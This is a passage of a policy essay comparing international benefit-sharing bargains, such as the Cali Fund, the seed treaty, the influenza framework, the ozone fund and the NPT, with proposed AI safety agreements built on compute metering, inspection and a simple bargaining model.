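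Security terms have some value for safety, since nobody can keep a stolen model within safe limits. Inspectors who count chips to catch smugglers could use the same counts to find a secret training run. The Gulf deals are some evidence for the proposals to trade AI benefits for cooperation, because in return for chips a government accepted foreign officers, restrictions on its companies and a deadline for changing a national company's nationality. They are much weaker evidence that governments would accept limits on their own AI development, since the United States did not ask for any.

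### Metering, inspecting and cutting off compute

Suppose the United States and the middle-income country in the certification example did want a safety agreement covering the country's one large data centre. An inspector could start with the purchase records, count the chips in the racks, and check the total against the electricity meter. If the operator declares 2,000 chips but the building draws 30 megawatts, it is probably running nearer 10,000, at about 3 kilowatts a chip. The operator's billing records would show how many chips each customer used and for how long.

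From these figures, an inspector can calculate, without seeing a customer's data or model, the largest training run the customer could have done. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a company rented 760 of them, the limit in the November rule, and ran them at 40% of their top speed, it would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the certification scheme would require a licence. A training run a hundred times larger would take more than ten years on those chips, so a developer would have to rent far more, and inspectors could see the larger rental.

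Because compute is a service that someone has to keep providing, a safety agreement could make access to it conditional month by month. A cloud company could suspend a developer that refused a safety test and restore its access when it complied. Sequence data can't be controlled this way, because companies can search their own copies of the archive without anyone knowing. If a country broke the agreement, suppliers could withhold the next generation of chips. This penalty would take effect slowly, because existing chips would keep working, but it would grow as they aged.

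These checks have several weaknesses. A company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers, although slow connections between them make it hard to train one large model that way. Smuggled chips don't appear in purchase records. Better training methods would also weaken any fixed threshold over time. Nobody can recall a finished model once it has been copied. Inspectors could still meter the chips that run it, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

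Whoever can cut off compute for a safety breach can also do so for other reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from two leading American AI models, restoring access around the end of the month. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, uses the episode to argue that developing countries are renting a technology whose licence Washington can withdraw. It compares this to American nuclear assistance in the 1950s, which came with American oversight. The essay is a polemic, but a hospital whose diagnostic system ran on one of those models would have had no say in the decision and no time to prepare.

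A host that fears this has few other sources of chips. China is courting such governments, and 29 countries had joined its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as founding members by July 2026. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, which may be useful but do not replace a data centre's supply of chips.

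## What the cases share and where AI differs

The strength of a bargain's legal wording does not predict how much it delivers. Companies have paid less than $1 million under the seed treaty's binding contract, but $350 million for the flu network under a resolution that no court would enforce. The table compares the cases as they stood in late 2026.

| Bargain | What suppliers provide | Can they still withhold it? | Who pays | Is payment binding? | Delivered so far |
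|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol contracts | Physical samples, such as a soil microbe | Yes, if few other places have it | The firm or researcher that signs | Yes, by contract | No known total |
| Cali Fund | Published gene sequences | No | Large companies, if they choose | No | $7,085 |
| Plant treaty | Seed from a common pool | The seed, but not its published sequence | Seed companies, though governments gave most of the money | Only for some restricted varieties | $36.9 million by May 2025, $0.8 million of it from users |
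| High seas treaty | Ocean organisms and their sequences | No, because nobody owns them | Governments of developed members, for now | Yes | No known payments |
| Influenza framework | Flu viruses | New strains, yes | Makers of vaccines, drugs and tests | Vaccine promises by contract, yearly payments by resolution | $350 million, and promises of about 11% of pandemic vaccine |
| Pandemic Agreement | Pathogens and their sequences | Samples, but not published sequences | Manufacturers that take part | By contract, once the annex exists | Nothing |
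| US specimen agreements | Pathogen samples and data | Yes, until a country sends them | The US government | Only if funds are available | Health aid, and promises about future products |
| AI training data | Text, speech, health records and DNA | Only what developers have not copied | AI developers | By private contract, while India's law is still a proposal | A few private deals, such as Cameroon's with Basecamp |
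| Data-centre hosting | Land, electricity and capital | Yes, but most hosts have rivals | The United States, by letting chips in | No, Washington can change its rules | Chip approvals in the Gulf, with few buildings finished |
| Chip manufacture | Chips and the machines that make them | Yes, for years | Customers | Yes, by ordinary sale | The market price |

Ten cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since several share negotiators, treaty definitions and reluctant industries, but they can help test five lessons that people might draw from the Cali Fund's failure. The lessons are to settle what the bargain covers before the material is public, make payment a condition of access, protect payers from double claims, avoid postponing the terms, and expect powerful outsiders to offer separate deals. Each lesson has at least one case in the table that fits it poorly.

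### Settling the scope before publication

The Convention, the seed treaty and the influenza framework all began with rules for physical material. By the time governments tried to add sequence data, the databases were open and companies had their own copies.

However, deciding early to cover sequence data has not raised money by itself. The high seas treaty and the Pandemic Agreement both covered it from the start, and companies still owe nothing under either.

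Deciding late has not ruled out payment. The Cali rules and India's proposed royalty could both apply to material that companies copied years ago. Neither is backed by a law that makes companies pay, but a government could pass one at any time.

Once data is published, its supplier can no longer refuse access, but governments can still charge companies that sell in their markets. This power is of little use to a small country, where companies make few sales.

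### Payment as the price of access

Vaccine makers that used the flu network signed contracts and paid, while companies that used GenBank mostly did neither. The seed treaty makes it hard to conclude from this that payment works when it is a condition of access. Users must accept the standard contract to get seed from the treaty's pool, yet they paid only about 43,000 dollars a year on average between 2006 and 2025. Flu manufacturers have paid about 25 million dollars a year, nearly 600 times as much, even though the commercial seed market is, if anything, larger than the flu vaccine market.

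Breeders had lawful ways to avoid the charge. The isiXhosa speech licence also charges for access, and its designers have reported no paying customers. Basecamp, however, agreed to pay Cameroon because it wanted DNA data that its competitors lack.

The flu network and the chip makers have customers who must keep coming back, while a firm that has downloaded a gene sequence can use its copy forever. The lesson still holds in a narrower form, which is to tie payment to something the user will need again.

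### Double claims

Governments broadly accept that companies worry about paying into the Cali Fund and then facing a claim from the country of origin. Certificates are meant to prevent such claims, and the President's draft decision at COP17, published by the CBD, describes them as "one of the important means to increase capitalization" of the fund.

The seed treaty and the influenza framework each already give users a single set of terms. The influenza framework raised hundreds of millions of dollars from users while the seed treaty raised almost nothing, so a single set of terms can't explain the difference.

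A rule against double claims could matter more to AI developers. A company that trains one model on DNA and another on books could face a request from the Cali Fund, a royalty to a country like Cameroon under a private contract, an obligation under the pathogen annex and a statutory charge in India. No treaty body could waive all four. The rule is therefore worth having, but it would take away some of the little leverage provider countries have left, and there is no evidence that it would bring in much money without a duty to pay.

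### Postponed terms

The influenza framework is close to a natural experiment on delay. Its negotiators settled the virus contracts and the yearly payment in 2011, and both have operated ever since. They postponed a decision on sequence data, and fifteen years later the framework still does not cover it. Under the Convention, governments agreed in 2022 that companies should share their gains from sequence data, but the next working group does not report until 2028, twelve years after Namibia raised the subject.

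By contrast, in Lima in 2025, the seed treaty's developing-country members rejected a new contract whose rates would have been set later. They kept the old contract, which raises almost nothing. They may have been right to distrust the offer, but insisting on complete terms did not lead to an agreement on them.

Who loses out while talks continue matters more. Companies can use sequence data free while governments argue over the Cali Fund, and countries that supply pathogens have no promise of doses while the pathogen annex is unfinished. The high seas treaty requires developed members to pay a fixed contribution until the conference agrees on something better. That contribution may be too small to speed up the talks, but this is the only one of the three cases in which delay costs the richer side money.

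### Separate deals

The American health agreements are the clearest example of a country outside a treaty using separate deals to get around it, though Indonesia's plan to supply Baxter directly came earlier. Separate deals are normal in computing, where the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each negotiated their own chip supply with Washington.

Suppliers get separate offers when they can still refuse, so the offers are partly a sign of bargaining strength. Nobody has offered a country a separate deal for sequences already in GenBank or for web pages that developers have already scraped, and high seas organisms have no owner to bargain with. Separate deals can also leave a supplier better off, as Cameroon's contract with Basecamp probably did. They do damage when one country gives outsiders what a whole group was trying to withhold, as a single Ebola sample sent to the United States might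 do.

### A simple bargaining model

The following model shows how these pieces interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing about any real country.

A supplier joins a bargain if

p × B + S − C ≥ O

Here B is the benefit the other side promises, and p is the chance that it arrives. S is the safety gain the supplier would lose by staying out, C is the cost of complying, and O is the supplier's best outside offer.

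The other side will promise at most

V × (1 − s) + G

V is the value of the supply, and s is the share of it that the other side could get elsewhere. G is the value of the supplier's cooperation apart from the supply, such as letting inspectors into a data centre.

Suppose the supply is worth 100 but the other side could replace 95% of it, as with web text in a language that many people write. The supply then justifies a promise of only 5. The supplier loses 10 by complying, gains 4 in safety and gives up an outside offer worth 2, so it needs an expected benefit of at least 8, which is more than the supply justifies.

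If the promised benefit has a 50% chance of arriving, it must be worth at least 16. The other side will offer that much only if it values the supplier's cooperation at 11 or more. If the chance is 90%, a benefit worth 8.9 is enough, and the other side need only value the cooperation at 3.9. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Promise needed when p = 0.5 | G needed | Promise needed when p = 0.9 | G needed |
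|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 11 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| The safety gain comes whether or not the supplier joins (S = 0) | 24 | 19 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| A rival makes a better offer (O = 8) | 28 | 23 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| The supply is harder to replace (s = 0.8) | 16 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Outsiders lose 5 through trade penalties (O = −5) | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Raising the promise's reliability, p, from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the cooperation needed from 11 to 3.9. With p at 0.5, the same reduction would require the share that the other side could replace to fall from 95% to about 88%. Countries whose data is already on everyone's servers can't lower that share, but negotiators can make a promise more reliable by the way they write the treaty.

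The row on safety gains reflects the old problem of free riding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, raises the concern that states and companies may leave the effort to others because AI safety benefits everybody, including those who did not pay for it. A country that expects to be protected anyway has an S close to zero, and the promise needed to bring it in is 50% larger. Only a country whose absence would seriously weaken the regime loses much safety by staying out.

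The model also explains the Cali Fund more simply than the argument over certificates does. Because a company already has a copy of the data, it can replace nearly all of the supply and gains little from a provider country's cooperation, so it would willingly promise almost nothing. The governments that wanted developing countries to accept the 2022 conservation targets did value cooperation, and they made concessions to get it. They then asked companies, which had gained least from the agreement, to pay into a voluntary fund. UNDP's *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026) describes the fund as the first of its kind to rely on private companies as principal contributors.

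The numbers don't reflect that a larger promise is probably harder to keep, so p should fall as B rises. The ceiling also applies only to promises a government means to honour, because one that expects to default can offer almost anything. In the formula, a threat has the same effect as a gift. The trade penalty in the last row makes joining attractive only by making refusal worse, which is the danger of coercion that GovAI raised about AI benefits.

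### The ozone treaty's fund

The governments that wanted cooperation on the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, paid for it themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Industrial countries had caused most of the damage, but China and India expected to make many more refrigerators and would not join without money and technology.

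In June 1990, governments meeting in London amended the Montreal Protocol to include a financial mechanism for developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that Britain was ready to give at least 9 million dollars to a three-year programme, rising to 15 million if other major consumers joined. The extra 6 million was what Britain would add in return for their cooperation. Diplomats seldom come closer to putting a figure on G, though this was only one country's opening offer.

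The amendment also tightened the rules on trade with countries outside the treaty (ECOLEX, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*), so staying out became less attractive. It recognised that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving money and technology. If rich countries failed to pay, a poorer country had a legal ground for falling behind. That link, which the Cali Fund lacks, made the promise of support more believable.

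The resulting Multilateral Fund began with a budget of 160 million dollars for 1991 to 1993 and reached 965 million for 2024 to 2026. Its adopted budgets total about 6.2 billion dollars, although some of that may be unspent money carried over between periods. Developed countries pay according to the UN's scale for dividing its own costs, so no company has to decide whether to contribute. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, says members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

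The ozone fund looked less successful in its early years. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (June 1995) reported that India had received just over 10 million dollars, against an expected 2 billion. Anyone judging the fund then might have called it a failure, which is a reason for some patience with the Cali Fund. The ozone fund, though, at least had hundreds of millions of dollars in its budget by its fourth year.

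The treaty has not settled funding permanently either. Its expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November, governments agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57% of that, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was unspent funds. Even so, developing countries could argue from the panel's independent estimate, while countries hoping for money from the Cali Fund have no such figure.

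Of the five lessons, the ozone case best supports the one about postponed terms, because donors started a small programme within a year of the amendment and enlarged it later. It counts against making payment a condition of access, since nobody needed a permit or a contract with a supplier. It also shows that scope can grow, since governments added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016. These substitute chemicals spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first targets for reducing them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

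In one respect, the comparison makes AI proposals look more workable than they are. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and a country that gave up the old refrigerants lost nothing of military value. A state with a large AI industry would give up far more by stopping its largest training runs. In the model, its C might be 100 instead of 10, and no plausible fund would cover that.

### The civilian nuclear promise

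The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a sacrifice closer to this one. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) list this kind of assistance among the ways security agreements attract members, and suggest that an AI agreement might include sharing safe applications for the same purpose.

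The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which predates the treaty, promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish violators itself, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, but the promise of assistance may explain only a little of this, because most of them had no weapons programme to give up. Members finance much of the assistance through voluntary contributions.

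Civilian nuclear help sometimes made the danger worse. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008, supplier countries lifted their ban on nuclear trade with India after an American campaign. India then got much of the treaty's reward without signing it. Members can weaken a treaty by making a separate deal with an outsider, just as outsiders can by tempting members away, which is the more usual concern.

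In Iran's case, both sides failed to keep promises. Iran hid part of its nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. After years of sanctions, a 2015 agreement gave it relief in return for limits on the programme and closer inspection. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018, and that Iran at first kept complying, then gradually reduced its compliance. A government that Washington offers AI benefits in return for inspections could reasonably worry that it might keep its side and still lose the benefits when the administration changes.

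The disarmament promise had no date or measure of progress, and non-nuclear states have complained about it ever since. This supports the warning against postponing terms. Yet the treaty has held for more than half a century with that promise unfulfilled, probably because most members value their neighbours' restraint for its own sake, which the model represents as a large S. The safety a bargain provides can be enough to keep a country in it, if the country really would lose that safety by leaving.

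Inspection matters at least as much as the benefits. The Biological Weapons Convention had no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme under it that stayed secret until defectors revealed it. Scientists can check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring the chemicals in the air, which is possible for few other treaties. They have found that atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, don't match the emissions that countries report. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI agreement would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and inspectors.

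### Where AI differs

A handful of firms and two governments dominate advanced AI, which makes the field more like the flu vaccine industry than like the thousands of companies that might owe money to the Cali Fund. One state may gain enough from safer AI to pay for much of it alone. Economists call a group with such a member a "privileged group" because free riders do not deter that member from paying. Blomquist and colleagues also point out a drawback of this concentration, which is that cooperation on safety depends on a few decision-makers. If one of the two governments refuses, nobody of similar size can take its place.

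The old division between rich payers and poor recipients would also fit AI badly. China counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty, but it leads in AI and offers benefits to other states. An AI fund that began with the 1990 list of rich countries would leave out China, one of its two most important contributors. Governments at COP17 had a similar argument over conservation money, when some major economies pushed for more countries to pay. They agreed that countries wanting to join the donors could say so in confidential talks before COP18, Carbon Brief reports.

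Metering compute monthly would let both sides of a bargain deliver in small steps. Suppose a leader promises a year of computing time in return for a year of inspections. If the compute comes at the end, the host could allow twelve months of inspections and get nothing. If both sides deliver monthly, neither can lose more than about a month's worth. This is the most practical way to raise p, and none of the genetic bargains had it, though the yearly need for flu strains comes close. It limits the host's loss on what it has already given, but the leader could still cut off compute later.

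**Faster change.** The sequence dispute will have lasted at least twelve years when governments review the Cali Fund in 2028. An AI model promised at the start of talks that long would be worth little by the end. Open models trail the best models by months, so even an eighteen-month delay like the one over the pathogen annex could erase most of an offer's value. Promises of money or a share of current computing capacity would hold their value better than a promise of a named model.

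The rules also have to keep up. Under the ozone treaty, governments can tighten limits on chemicals already listed through a decision that binds every member without another round of ratification, and they reset the fund's budget every three years. Governments could change the compute thresholds in an AI treaty the same way, though they might be less willing to accept this for a technology their armies depend on.

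Unlike seeds or vaccines, some AI benefits are risky to share. Blomquist and colleagues note that this can be true even of safety research, because some of it also makes systems more capable. In the ozone case, a factory that received money for new refrigeration equipment became less harmful by using it, whereas in the nuclear case, a country that received a research reactor moved closer to a bomb. AI benefits similar to the refrigeration equipment would include secure data centres, laboratories that test models, and the staff to run them. Unrestricted copies of the most powerful models are closer to the reactor.

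Ministers who want doctors, tutors and jobs may see a testing laboratory as mainly a benefit to the country paying for it, which would limit the appeal of offering one. A bargain would probably also need some ordinary benefits, such as medical tools.

In the safety proposals, which run in the opposite direction, the side with the technology pays, and what the other country supplies hardly matters. The first part of the ceiling, V × (1 − s), may therefore be close to zero. The ceiling would then depend almost entirely on G, which is small for a country without large data centres.

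The ozone fund nevertheless reaches small countries. It has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, about $1.9 million each. Wide membership was worth paying for partly because production could move to wherever the rules were weakest. Training runs could in principle move too, which gives a leader some reason to sign up countries that have no large data centres yet. That reason is weaker than it was for refrigerators, because buyers in the World Bank's trade model avoid most poor hosts even when their electricity is cheap.

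The reversal also changes who has to prove what. Under the Cali Fund, provider countries want to know whether companies have used their sequences and paid. In a safety bargain, the leader would want to inspect the recipient's data centres, while the recipient would want proof that the benefits will keep coming and that the leader is following the same safety rules at home. Leading states have been much more willing to design checks on recipients than to submit to checks on themselves.
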